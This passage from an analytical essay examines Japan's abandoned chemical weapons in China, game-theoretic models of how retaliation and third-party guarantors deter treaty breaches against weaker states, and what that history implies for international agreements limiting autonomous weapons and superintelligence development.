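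People began to find these abandoned chemical weapons almost at once. In 1987, workers in Fulaerji, in Heilongjiang province, set fire to liquid from a barrel to find out what it was. The liquid was mustard agent, and more than 200 people were hurt. In 1991, leaking phosgene rounds made 20 people ill at a school in Hebei. Xinhua's *Japanese abandoned WWII chemical weapons continue to threaten public security in China* (August 2026) reported that a leak in Jilin province had contaminated two Japanese disposal workers.

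China's foreign ministry says abandoned chemical weapons have caused more than 2,000 casualties since 1945, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). The number is plausible but hard to check. Deng and Evans could link only about 500 injuries and five or six deaths to particular incidents up to the mid-1990s, though many accidents in villages must have left no record. The ministry's spokesman also said gas had caused more than 200,000 casualties during the war, two and a half times Ji's estimate, but gave no source.

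For a long time the Japanese government said it lacked evidence of who owned the weapons, and that its army had sent only incapacitating agents such as tear gas to China. This was close to what Tojo had told Beebe. Joint surveys with China, which began in 1991 while the convention was being negotiated, forced Japan to give up both claims. The convention requires a state to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory and to pay for the work. Japan accepted this responsibility in a 1999 memorandum with China, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026).

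Nobody knows how many munitions there are. The two best-known estimates, 700,000 and two million, do not cover the same area.

| Number of munitions | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | All of China, including 1,800,000 in Jilin | Chinese government, 1992 |
| 700,000 | Jilin only | Japanese members of a joint survey, 1996 |
| 300,000–400,000 | The burial pits at Haerbaling, in Jilin | Japan's declaration |
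| Well over 100,000 | The same pits | Japan's own later estimate |
| 183,241 | Recovered in all of China by March 2026 | Japanese project records |
| 149,378 | Destroyed by the end of February 2026 | Japanese government |

The Chinese estimate now looks too high, since decades of searching have turned up less than a tenth of that number. But the search is clearly incomplete. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts more than 120 places where people have found the weapons. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's records, crews recovered 17,405 items outside Haerbaling in the year to March 2025, almost as many as in the previous 14 years combined.

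The destruction figures overstate Japan's progress. In January 2026 the OPCW counted 174,417 declared items, of which Japan had destroyed 86 per cent. A month later Michii gave the same number destroyed but 183,133 declared, which lowers the share to 82 per cent. The new total is almost exactly the number of munitions that crews had recovered by then. "Declared" therefore seems to mean weapons already found, so the percentage leaves out whatever is still in the ground.

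Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. The convention originally required it to finish by April 2007. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) lists an extension to 2012, followed by plans in 2012, 2017 and 2022. The latest, OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), gives Japan until the end of 2027 to clear Haerbaling and destroy the weapons in storage elsewhere that it had declared by the end of 2022. For most later finds, the plan requires only "best efforts" or sets no final date, so Japan could meet the 2027 deadline and still have years of work left.

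Whether Japan can clear Haerbaling in time depends on how many munitions the pits hold. The Cabinet Office reports that crews recovered a record 27,369 there in the year to March 2026, for a total of 100,163. At that rate they would reach about 150,000 by the end of 2027. That would be enough if Japan's own estimate is correct and the true number is not near the top of its range. If the pits instead hold the 300,000 to 400,000 that Japan declared, the work would take seven to eleven years from March 2026.

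Progress elsewhere has been poor. The mobile plants that handle most of the other weapons destroyed only one item that year, according to the Cabinet Office. In November 2026, China complained that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent (Xinhua, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026). China has a political interest in the complaint, but a cut of that size is hard to reconcile with a deadline thirteen months away.

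Better records of the burials would help locate the weapons. In November 2026 Jin Shicheng, a curator at the Unit 731 museum in Harbin, described archival evidence of a "cleanup unit" of about 70 men within Unit 516. Its job was to move, bury and abandon chemical weapons before the main Japanese forces retreated. According to Global Times' *New evidence of the Japanese troops' biological and chemical warfare crimes* (2026), the personnel records may give clues to the burial sites. The article mentions no site found this way, and hardly any of the men can still be alive.

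The lack of punishment probably left more people in danger from buried weapons. Prosecutors preparing a gas case in 1946 would have had good reason to ask Japanese officers what had happened to their munitions, while the men who buried them could still remember where. The answers might have been incomplete, because Soviet troops had captured many of the Kwantung Army's soldiers. But even a partial list of sites would have spared some of the labourers and farmers who found the weapons by accident.

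### Claims in Japanese courts

In 2002, the Tokyo District Court dismissed a compensation claim by victims of Japan's germ warfare, though it accepted that the army had spread disease in Chinese cities. It held that individuals could not claim compensation from Japan under international law, and that Japan and China had settled the question of state responsibility between them. Judge Iwata suggested that any relief was a matter for parliament. The Tokyo High Court upheld the dismissal in 2005, and the Supreme Court rejected the last appeal in 2007.

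The Japanese government relies on the joint communiqué of 1972, in which China gave up its demand for war reparations. Deng and Evans cite estimates of 500 to 600 billion dollars for China's losses in the war, and quote a specialist who thought Japan feared that abandoned chemical weapons would reopen the question of reparations.

People injured by the abandoned weapons had a somewhat better legal argument, because they could blame the government for failing to act since the war. One was a dredger worker named Li, whose hands and scalp blistered in 1974 after he tried to free a gas shell from a pump, and who had to give up his job. Fourteen victims and bereaved relatives sued in Tokyo in December 1996. In September 2003 the district court ruled that the government should have acted to prevent such accidents and awarded the plaintiffs about 190 million yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned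 the award in 2007.

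## When does fear of retaliation fail to protect a weaker party?

Game theorists who study repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other again and again, have a simple condition for when a party will keep a rule that no higher authority can enforce. The condition helps to explain how Japan could keep the rule against using gas with one enemy and break it with another, and what an outside power would have had to do to protect China.

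### The gain from a breach and its cost

A party keeps the rule if

g ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

Here g is what the party gains by breaking the rule once, and L is what it loses in each later period because others punish it. δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a loss in the next period counts today. It is below 1 because people are impatient and the dealings may end before the punishment arrives. Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, uses the same condition for trade agreements and points out that δ also depends on how long the other side takes to notice a breach and respond.

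Suppose δ is 0.9. A loss of 1 in the next period then counts as 0.9 today, the same loss a period later counts as 0.81, then 0.729, and so on. If the punishment never ends, these numbers add up to 9, which is δ/(1 − δ). A punishment that makes the offender lose L in every period therefore counts as a loss of 9L today.

Now suppose the gain from a breach is 3, and the offender is equally patient and ruthless whether the victim is strong or weak. A strong victim can impose a loss of 2 per period, which counts as 18, so the offender does better to keep the rule. A weak victim can impose a loss of only 0.1 per period, which counts as 0.9, so the offender breaks the rule.

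L includes only the extra harm that depends on the breach, so China's L is small even though its armies fought Japan for eight years. China was already fighting as hard as it could, and would have done so whether or not Japan used gas. The American trade sanctions of 1941 do not count toward L either. Washington justified them by Japanese aggression in general, so Japan could not have escaped them by giving up gas.

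The law of war did not make up for China's inability to retaliate, because it had itself grown out of rules that depended on reciprocity, as *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues.

### Adding a guarantor

Suppose an outside power promises to punish the offender on the weak victim's behalf. If it acts, it imposes a loss of 2 per period, as much as a strong victim could. Let p be the probability the offender assigns to the outside power acting. The expected punishment is then 0.9 + 18p, which reaches 3 when p is about 0.12, so believing there is about a one in eight chance that the outside power will act is enough to deter the offender.

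A victim and its guarantor can punish an attack only if they can trace it to the offender. If the chance of tracing it is d, the expected punishment falls to d(0.9 + 18p). Even if the guarantor is certain to act, d must be at least about 0.16 for deterrence to work.

| Who can punish | Expected loss per period | What it counts as today | Is a gain of 3 worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong victim | 2 | 18 | No |
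| Weak victim | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Weak victim, guarantor with p = 0.12 | 0.34 | 3.06 | No, barely |
| Weak victim, certain guarantor, d = 0.16 | 0.336 | 3.02 | No, barely |
| Weak victim, certain guarantor, d = 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.89 | Yes |

A guarantor will retaliate only if the attack is traced and it then chooses to act, so the two probabilities multiply. If the chance of tracing an attack is 0.2, the chance that the guarantor acts, p, has to rise from 0.12 to about 0.78 to deter it. This problem is much greater for plague, which can pass for a natural epidemic, than for gas.

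The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the gain from a gas attack in these units, and other choices would make deterrence harder. If the punishment lasts three periods instead of forever, p must be about 0.57. If δ falls below 0.6, perhaps because the offender's leaders expect to lose the war soon, even the strong victim cannot deter them.

The victim's weakness can also raise g, because gas achieves more against soldiers without masks. If that doubles the gain to 6, p must be about 0.28. Conversely, masks good enough to bring the gain below 0.9 would protect the weak victim even without a guarantor. In this example, they would have had to cut the gain by more than two-thirds, which is a lot to ask, but supplying them would not have required any other government to go to war.

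### Why was so low a bar not met?

The United States twice promised publicly to retaliate, so a one-in-eight chance that it would do so seems a low requirement. Japanese gas attacks in China nevertheless increased after the first promise.

Fear of retaliation fails to protect a weaker party mainly because retaliating brings risks and burdens for the guarantor. The probability p is the offender's estimate of how likely the guarantor is to punish a breach after it has happened. If punishing would do the guarantor more harm than good, it will probably do nothing, and an offender who understands this will treat p as close to zero. For the United States, using gas against Japan meant risking a gas war in Europe and filling scarce ships with a weapon its commanders did not want. The benefits were some protection for Chinese troops and the president's reputation for keeping his word. Nothing in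 the US government's behaviour suggests that it thought these benefits justified the risk and the use of shipping.

A heavier threatened punishment doesn't necessarily deter better. One ten times as heavy would need a p of only about 0.01, but heavier punishments are usually harder for the guarantor to carry out, so p falls too. Roosevelt promised retaliation "in full measure", which may have been the hardest kind to believe. In the example, a loss of 0.25 per period is enough to deter an offender who is sure of it. A modest embargo that was certain to follow each use of gas might have protected China better than a threat to bomb Tokyo with gas.

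The promise was also less credible because it came late. The condition describes a party deciding whether to break a rule for the first time, but by June 1942 Japan had been using gas in China for almost five years. Every unpunished attack had given its officers another reason to set p low, so the promise had to persuade them that American policy had changed.

### Third parties in trade

Maggi asked what use the World Trade Organization could be when it cannot enforce its own rules. He models three countries that trade with one another. In each pair, the stronger country would lose less from a trade war, or even gain from it. In his extreme case, each country buys only from one neighbour and sells only to the other. The buyer would gain from a trade war with its supplier, so the supplier cannot deter it alone, and agreements between pairs of countries achieve nothing. If the third country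 helps punish the buyer, some cooperation becomes possible.

Third parties add nothing in this model when every pair is evenly matched. That is surprising, because two punishers ought to frighten an offender more than one. But a country that expects punishment from everybody may as well cheat everybody at once, which doubles its gain along with its loss. Maggi concludes that third-party sanctions are needed only against strong countries that cheat weak ones, and that they should be no heavier than necessary. One reason for keeping them light is that observers sometimes mistake honest conduct for cheating. (A guarantor that acted on every allegation would have punished the United States in 1952 for germ attacks in Korea that very probably never happened.)

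The theory describes China's position well, except that it understates how much punishing a cheat can harm the punisher. In Maggi's model, a government punishes by returning to the tariffs it would choose if there were no agreement, so it has no reason to hold back. He does consider third countries losing something extra when they punish, but only a very small amount. A country that started a gas war on another's behalf would stand to lose far more. An embargo is closer to what he models, but Britain and France had reason to fear that even this would lead to a confrontation with Japan.

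The model also implies that in a large community, each third country needs to threaten only a tiny share of the punishment. But these small shares add up to the full punishment only if nearly every country contributes, and the United States, Japan's main supplier of oil, was not in the League of Nations.

Maggi argues for a central institution mainly because it can verify breaches and tell everyone about them. He also shows that a government gains nothing by blocking an investigation if the others can see the refusal and punish it as they would the original offence. The League of Nations had a rather similar rule, but when Japan's refusal made sanctions possible in 1938, almost nobody wanted to impose them. By then, at least for gas, the difficulty was much more in punishing breaches than in detecting them.

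It is harder to establish whether third-party punishment works in practice. Maggi acknowledges that WTO members had never openly imposed sanctions together. He thinks the implicit threat still restrained strong countries, since none had blatantly and repeatedly broken the main rules. He may be right, but strong countries could have had other reasons to comply. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* reports that statistical tests have repeatedly found either no link or a negative one between international cooperation on sanctions and their success. This suggests that a large coalition does not guarantee results, but it does not refute Maggi, because a threat that works never leads to a sanction and so is never counted in the statistics.

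### When the whole community punishes

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studies communities whose members keep changing partners, so a cheated party may never meet the cheat again, but others can punish the cheat instead. He shows that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to itself.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* describes how contagion can sustain cooperation in large groups. One breach sets off others, which spread through the community, and the prospect of this general breakdown deters the first offender. This mechanism would have protected China very poorly. A victim without gas cannot retaliate in kind, so it cannot start the contagion. If a better-armed state had started it on China's behalf, the gas attacks would have spread to people who had done nothing wrong. Washington feared that gas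 warfare would spread to Europe in this way.

In Kandori's second result, members need more information, but enforcement does less damage. Each member carries a label that shows whether it has broken the rules, and the others treat it accordingly. Somebody has to assign the label, but the League Council did not even name Japan in its May 1938 resolution on gas.

### Evidence from other wars

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow argues that states enforce these laws on one another through reciprocity, and that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) describes the data in detail. Morrow and his colleague Hyeran Jo divided the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 into pairs of enemies. They scored how serious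 and how frequent each side's violations against the other were on nine issues, including prisoners, bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. Morrow groups the scores into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance.

Of the issues Morrow compares, chemical and biological weapons have the best record of compliance. In 79 of 102 pairs of opponents, neither side committed a reported violation. Both sides did in nine of the other 23 pairs, and only one side did in the remaining 14. Where there was a violation, the two sides' conduct differed by about one level on average, a wider gap than on any other issue. This gap is surprising because retaliation is usually fast. Across all the issues together, Morrow estimates that a side had almost a five-in-six chance of answering a first violation with one of its own within five days.

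The condition predicts one-sided use if the victims mostly had no gas. Morrow's summary figures do not show how many had gas, but he discusses Japan and China directly. He looks at 17 serious violations that came early in a war, when his statistics suggested that a violation was unlikely. He judges that in 11 of them, breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated. Japan's use of gas against China, which he dates from 18 July 1937, is one of the 11, because China had no chemical weapons to match it. Italy's bombing of Ethiopia, which had too few aircraft to respond, is another.

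According to his model, a party with such an advantage should use it from the start, because waiting wastes it. Japan did begin within two weeks of the outbreak of full-scale war, but with irritants, and Tokyo did not formally order the use of mustard gas or lewisite until almost two years later. This gradual escalation would fit an army that was learning as it went that nobody would punish it, but its field commanders' reluctance could also explain the delay.

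Morrow's coding makes the overall record for gas look better than it is. He left countries without an air force out of the figures on bombing, since they could not have broken the rules. But he assumed that any country could have made gas, and counted the absence of reported use as full compliance. A country like China would therefore count as complying fully with a ban it had no means of breaking, so the 79 pairs with no reported use of gas cannot all be counted as successes for deterrence. Morrow also warns that when both sides comply, he cannot tell from his data whether they feared retaliation or simply chose to hold back.

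He also finds no regular sign that states answer a violation on one issue with a violation on another, such as mistreating prisoners in response to gas. The test could miss individual cases, but it suggests that a victim without gas does not usually find another way to retaliate. The relative power of the two sides also has little effect on compliance in his data. This does not necessarily contradict the argument about weakness, because his measure compares the general strength of two countries. China had an enormous population but lacked the ability to answer in kind.

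Control may matter as well as fear. Morrow finds that compliance is best on issues where individual soldiers have little chance to break the rules on their own, and soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it. If so, the recall of gas munitions from Japanese troops in the Pacific in 1944 helped the rule against using gas to hold there, although the high command ordered the recall because it feared retaliation.

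### Habit, morality or fear?

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) gives a different explanation for restraint in the Second World War, based on the cultures of military organisations, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. In his account, an army that sees gas as alien to its way of war will neglect it even when it might be useful, and a navy devoted to submarines will resist any limits on them. In his later book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), Morrow accepts that this explanation overlaps with his own but holds that law also shapes how such practices arise.

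American commanders showed little interest in gas, and organisational culture explains their army's conduct better than it explains the Japanese army's. The Japanese army's habits changed to suit its situation. Its commanders got over their dislike of gas within a year of fighting in China, and it stopped teaching gas attacks only after the high command had forbidden such attacks against the West.

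Richard Price explains the gas taboo primarily by moral norms. If governments felt bound by the ban mainly toward other "civilised" states, that could explain why Japan used gas against China but not against the United States, even if gas stockpiles played no part.

The political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco doubt that either law or morality does much to protect civilians in war. In 2006 they published a study of the deliberate killing of civilians in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed no fewer civilians than others, even when both sides had signed. Ethnic or religious differences between the enemies did not explain the killing either, which counts against the idea that outsiders get less protection. States killed more civilians when doing so seemed useful. Deaths were higher in long wars, wars of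 attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars for expansive aims, all of which describe Japan's war in China.

These authors write mostly about g in the condition, and Morrow mostly about L. Their results conflict less than they seem, because Morrow also finds that compliance is worse on the treatment of civilians than on any other issue. Soldiers can harm civilians without special weapons or permission, and civilians can rarely retaliate. Gas is therefore a better test of whether retaliation can enforce a rule.

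If an army's culture determines whether it uses gas, the army should treat all its enemies in much the same way at any one time. Japan's army plainly treated Chinese and American troops differently. But this difference doesn't show whether fear of retaliation or morality restrained Japan against the Americans, because China both lacked gas and was not among the states that the great powers treated as equals.

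To separate fear of retaliation from a sense of who counts as civilised, we need a case where the two would lead an army to act differently. If a despised enemy had gas, or had a protector certain to use it, an army moved only by fear would spare that enemy, while one moved only by a sense of who counts as civilised would attack. The Filipino troops on Bataan in 1942 come fairly close to this case. They presumably had no gas, and the Philippines was an American possession, not one of the recognised powers. But they were fighting beside American soldiers, so gas used on them would have hit Americans too. Grunden reports no gas attack there, which favours fear as the explanation, but the absence of a report from one battle is weak evidence.

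A better test would be whether attacks fall during a war once the victim acquires gas, as they should if fear matters most. Iraq and Iran were both parties to the Geneva Protocol when Iraq began using gas in the 1980s, and Morrow notes that Iran later retaliated with gas, though on a much smaller scale. A dated list of Iraqi attacks before and after Iran retaliated could show whether retaliation had any effect. Morrow's data can't be used for this comparison because they give each side one score for a whole war.

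The retaliation view has the most trouble explaining cases in which a state had gas but did not use it against an enemy that could hardly respond. The United States came close to this position in the summer of 1945, but it had other reasons to hold back, including the danger to Chinese civilians within Japan's reach, so its restraint does not clearly count against the view. A better test would be to find the wars in Morrow's data in which only one side had gas and count how often that side used it. If it usually did, fear of retaliation probably explains most of the restraint seen elsewhere; otherwise, habit or conscience must have protected many countries that could not protect themselves.

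## What would breaches against weaker states do to an AI agreement?

Governments could restrain AI by limiting how they use it, for example by banning weapons that pick and attack targets without a human operator, or cyberattacks that AI systems run on their own. They could also limit its development, for example by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Japan's record in China is most relevant to limits on use, because a state can break those limits against a victim of its choice.

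Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, treats gas in the Second World War as a case in which restraint held because both sides could retaliate. Any account of what would happen to a country in China's position under an AI agreement is inference, since no such agreement is in force yet.

### Which breaches can a state aim?

A ban on autonomous weapons could fail in much the same way as the ban on gas. A member could send drones that select their own targets against a poorly armed neighbour, but keep human operators in charge against an enemy with similar drones. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. However, activists cited in an Associated Press story, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News,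 2026), say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a wide scale.

A breach of such a ban would be harder to prove than a gas attack. In 1938 Dr Talbot could examine the soldiers' ulcerated skin, but a wrecked drone may not show whether a person approved the strike. The best evidence would be in the attacker's software and records, so a victim could know who attacked it and still be unable to show that the attacker broke the rule. A cyberattack would be more like the plague raids, because the victim may not even know who was responsible. As in the worked example of deterrence, a guarantor's promise is worth much less when an attack is hard to trace.

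Limits on development are different because a breach affects every member. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* argues that a state that controls highly capable AI would threaten the survival of its peers. If that is right, each strong state has its own reason to stop the breach, and weak states benefit without relying on anyone's promise. Roosevelt had to convince Japan that the United States would risk a gas war to protect the Chinese, whereas a government that thought a rival was about to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task) would be acting to save itself.

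A state that broke the agreement could still choose which countries to use the forbidden model against. It might placate its strongest rivals by giving them access to the model, and then use it against countries that had no way to object.

Weak states could also break a limit on AI development themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China halted development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In 1937, nobody worried that China would threaten the world with a gas arsenal. A treaty on AI development therefore has to constrain weak states as firmly as it protects them.

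### The Geneva talks of 2026

The most advanced talks on limiting use take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) had a fairly full draft by the end of 2025. The draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It bans their use "in all circumstances" if they are inherently indiscriminate or if nobody could use them lawfully. The law of war already forbids both, so the ban adds little.

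The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted more. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would have limited the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow briefly, which may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

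In September 2026 the text became weaker instead. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan Jingjing (2026), reporting the Post's findings for Xinhua, adds that requirements for weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way were also removed. The changes were made on the last day, in a closed session with the cameras off. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Xinhua had an obvious interest in repeating this story, but the Post had three sources and had seen documents.

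In November the convention's members met to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but that the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed by half past three on the final morning, after Russian objections. Members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press describes the outcome similarly.

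Consensus gives small countries a veto too, which lets them block a rule aimed at them but not obtain protection, because any state they fear can refuse. In 1938 the League Council also weakened its text on Japan in a secret session and left each member free to do nothing. The two cases are only partly alike, since the League was deciding whether to enforce a rule and the delegates in Geneva were still trying to write one.

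The countries that want binding rules could write a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold suggests. They would have plenty of support, since 163 states have backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But the major military powers would probably stay out, so the treaty would mostly protect its members from one another.

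### Treaties and threats to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a full draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that use more than 10²². An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus.

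| What a weak victim might need | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a breach | Each state investigates its own incidents | Any member can ask for an inspection, but the whole Council must approve it |
| Help for the victim | None | None in the articles on disputes and enforcement |
| A joint response | None | The Council can call for sanctions or recommend sabotage or military action |
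| A way out | No terms of its own | 12 months' notice; the leaver gives up its large clusters of AI chips and remains a possible target |

If the CCW text became a protocol, the convention's general rules would fill one of these gaps. A member that leaves remains bound for a year and, if it is at war when the year ends, until that war is over. Members also remain bound towards one another when a non-member joins the war. A similar rule would have kept the 1899 gas declaration binding between Japan and China after Pearl Harbor.

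Under the superintelligence draft, a small country that suspected the United States or China of illegal training could demand an explanation and receive one within five days. If it wanted an inspection, it would need the suspect's consent, because the draft does not make an accused Council member step aside. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default. Under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. (In practice, members have been reluctant to ask for one.)

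The draft also lets any member take "Protective Actions", such as sabotage, seizing chips and air strikes, against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. The other members promise not to retaliate. Every member has the same right to act, but few countries could bomb a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, while the two Council members could bomb one in almost any country. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but either of its two members could block a finding against itself.

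Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council, which they would allow to grow, on the grounds that no agreement would work without both countries and that a small body can act quickly. The treaty is meant to prevent human extinction, and if it did, people in the weakest countries would benefit as much as anyone. It would fail weak members mainly when the two powers excused each other's breaches, or when one power's breach was too small to frighten the other.

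*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarise the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival, and with some stabilising measures these threats could become a system of deterrence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that even Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on power. A state therefore does not need equally good AI to deter a rival, because a cyberweapon or a missile might be enough. China had nothing comparable to use against Japan's gas plants, and most countries today could not threaten an American or Chinese AI project either.

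*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the threats do not produce a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and that uncertainty about them makes miscalculation more likely. Weak states would suffer from such a miscalculation despite having no part in it. The strategy also deals only with bids for dominance. If a major power used its existing AI to shut down a small neighbour's electricity, its rivals' survival would not be at stake, so they would have no reason to respond with sabotage.

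### How one breach could damage the rest of the agreement

A state that breaks a limit on use learns from doing so, as the Japanese army did with gas in China. Software could make such lessons more valuable, because a developer can use recordings from one campaign to improve every drone it makes afterwards. But the army warned its officers that their lessons about gas might not carry over to a better-equipped enemy, and the same might be true of AI. A system that learned to find targets among people with no jamming equipment might do badly against an army with plenty. A state that breaks a training cap doesn't have this problem, because it gains the forbidden model itself.

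Weaker members may then stop trusting the agreement. China had little to gain from leaving the Geneva Protocol, since it could not make much gas anyway. But in 2025 five countries with more choice, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They feared Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was using mines in Ukraine. ThePrint mentioned recent European withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the autonomous weapons talks in March 2026. These countries were reacting to a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty, not to an unpunished breach by a member, and most other members stayed. Still, their decision shows that a government can quickly give up a weapons ban when it expects to be the victim.

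The superintelligence draft makes leaving very hard in order to prevent this. That might hold the agreement together, but it would also trap a member that had good reason to think the rules no longer protected it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A frightened member might also arm without leaving. The 2025 CCW draft lets states keep a few forbidden weapons for training and to develop countermeasures, and a neighbour could easily mistake this work for preparation to attack.

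Japan's generals claimed that "special smoke" was not poison gas, and a ban on autonomous weapons would invite similar excuses. Suppose an operator has two seconds to approve each target that a machine proposes, and always clicks yes. Because the operator has intervened, the weapon might fall outside the definition in the 2025 draft. An earlier draft, from July 2024, also covered weapons that need only nominal human input, but the 2025 draft omits this provision. Article 36, a British campaign group, supported it in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) because it would close loopholes.

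Other safeguards have been removed and restored during drafting. In January, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that drafters had deleted a requirement for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable effects. According to the ICRC, a similar requirement was back by July. In September, the United States and Russia got at least part of it removed again.

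Governments can also narrow a rule by announcing how they interpret it. In a United Nations transcript of the expert group's talks, Turkey says it understands that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and should not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That interpretation is sensible for a system that has to shoot down incoming missiles in seconds, but a government could also use it after an attack on a village to claim that it had broken no rule.

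A numerical limit is harder to stretch. Under the superintelligence draft, the parties treat any unauthorised training run above the cap as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner says. But the draft allows exemptions for activities that its technical body considers safe, and less invasive checks for sensitive sites such as military data centres. Both concessions are reasonable, and armies would probably refuse to take part without the lighter checks. However, the countries with the largest military data centres would gain the most from those checks, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could look unfair.

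An enforcer may also want the results of a breach more than it wants to punish the breach. The United States made this choice when it gave Ishii's staff immunity in exchange for their research results. The temptation could be greater with AI, since an enforcer could copy a trained model and start using it almost at once, whereas American scientists had to interpret autopsy reports.

Scher and colleagues' precedents for controlling dangerous research include the Alsos Mission, which captured German nuclear scientists, and Project Overcast, which recruited German rocket engineers to work for the United States. Both kept knowledge from the Soviet Union but also gave it to the United States. The International Science and Technology Center, which Scher and colleagues also cite, is a better model for a treaty. It was founded in 1994 and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

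The draft has some protection against this temptation. Inspectors checking an approved training run may not take data away, and members cannot access one another's declared models without the owner's permission. The rules for illegal models are looser. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the offender to give up its chips, but the listed penalties do not include destroying the model. The technical body must also give the United States and China everything it learns, including inspection results. If the two powers seized an illegal model from a third country, they might well decide that studying it was safer than deleting it.

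### The case for a partial agreement

Breaches against weak states might not bring down the whole agreement. The great powers' restraint with gas survived Japan's gas attacks on China, and governments later tightened the rules. If an AI agreement held up equally well, attacks on a few weak countries need not set off a race between the United States and China, which could be far worse for everyone, including those countries.

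Weak states would also gain nothing by rejecting an agreement that protects them badly, since without it they would face the same attacks as well as the dangers of an unrestrained race. This argument is very strong for superintelligence. If building it anywhere could kill everyone, a cap that only the leading powers respected and enforced would also protect people in non-member countries, a benefit the gas rules never offered the Chinese.

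The history of gas supports this argument better for limits on use than for limits on development. Many officers disliked gas, and armies could fight without it, so they gave up fairly little by not using it. AI has many civilian and military uses, so giving up better models would be a much greater sacrifice. Japan's gas attacks in China also did little to change the balance of power between Japan and the United States. A secret training run might change the balance between the strongest powers, and their restraint towards each other could then collapse quickly.

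Weak states may also be able to respond in ways that China could not. Gas required factories and tons of material, but a government can download an open AI model and run it on rented computers. Training a model is getting easier too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. The largest cluster of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Running at half its top speed, it could perform 10²² operations in about two weeks.

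AI would probably help a weaker state most in defence. A small country could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks, much as Chinese infantry could have used good gas masks. This would reduce what an attacker gained without anyone having to retaliate. Retaliating is riskier because a stronger state has better defences, could answer a cyberattack with missiles, and can use the same cheap methods with thousands of times more computing power.

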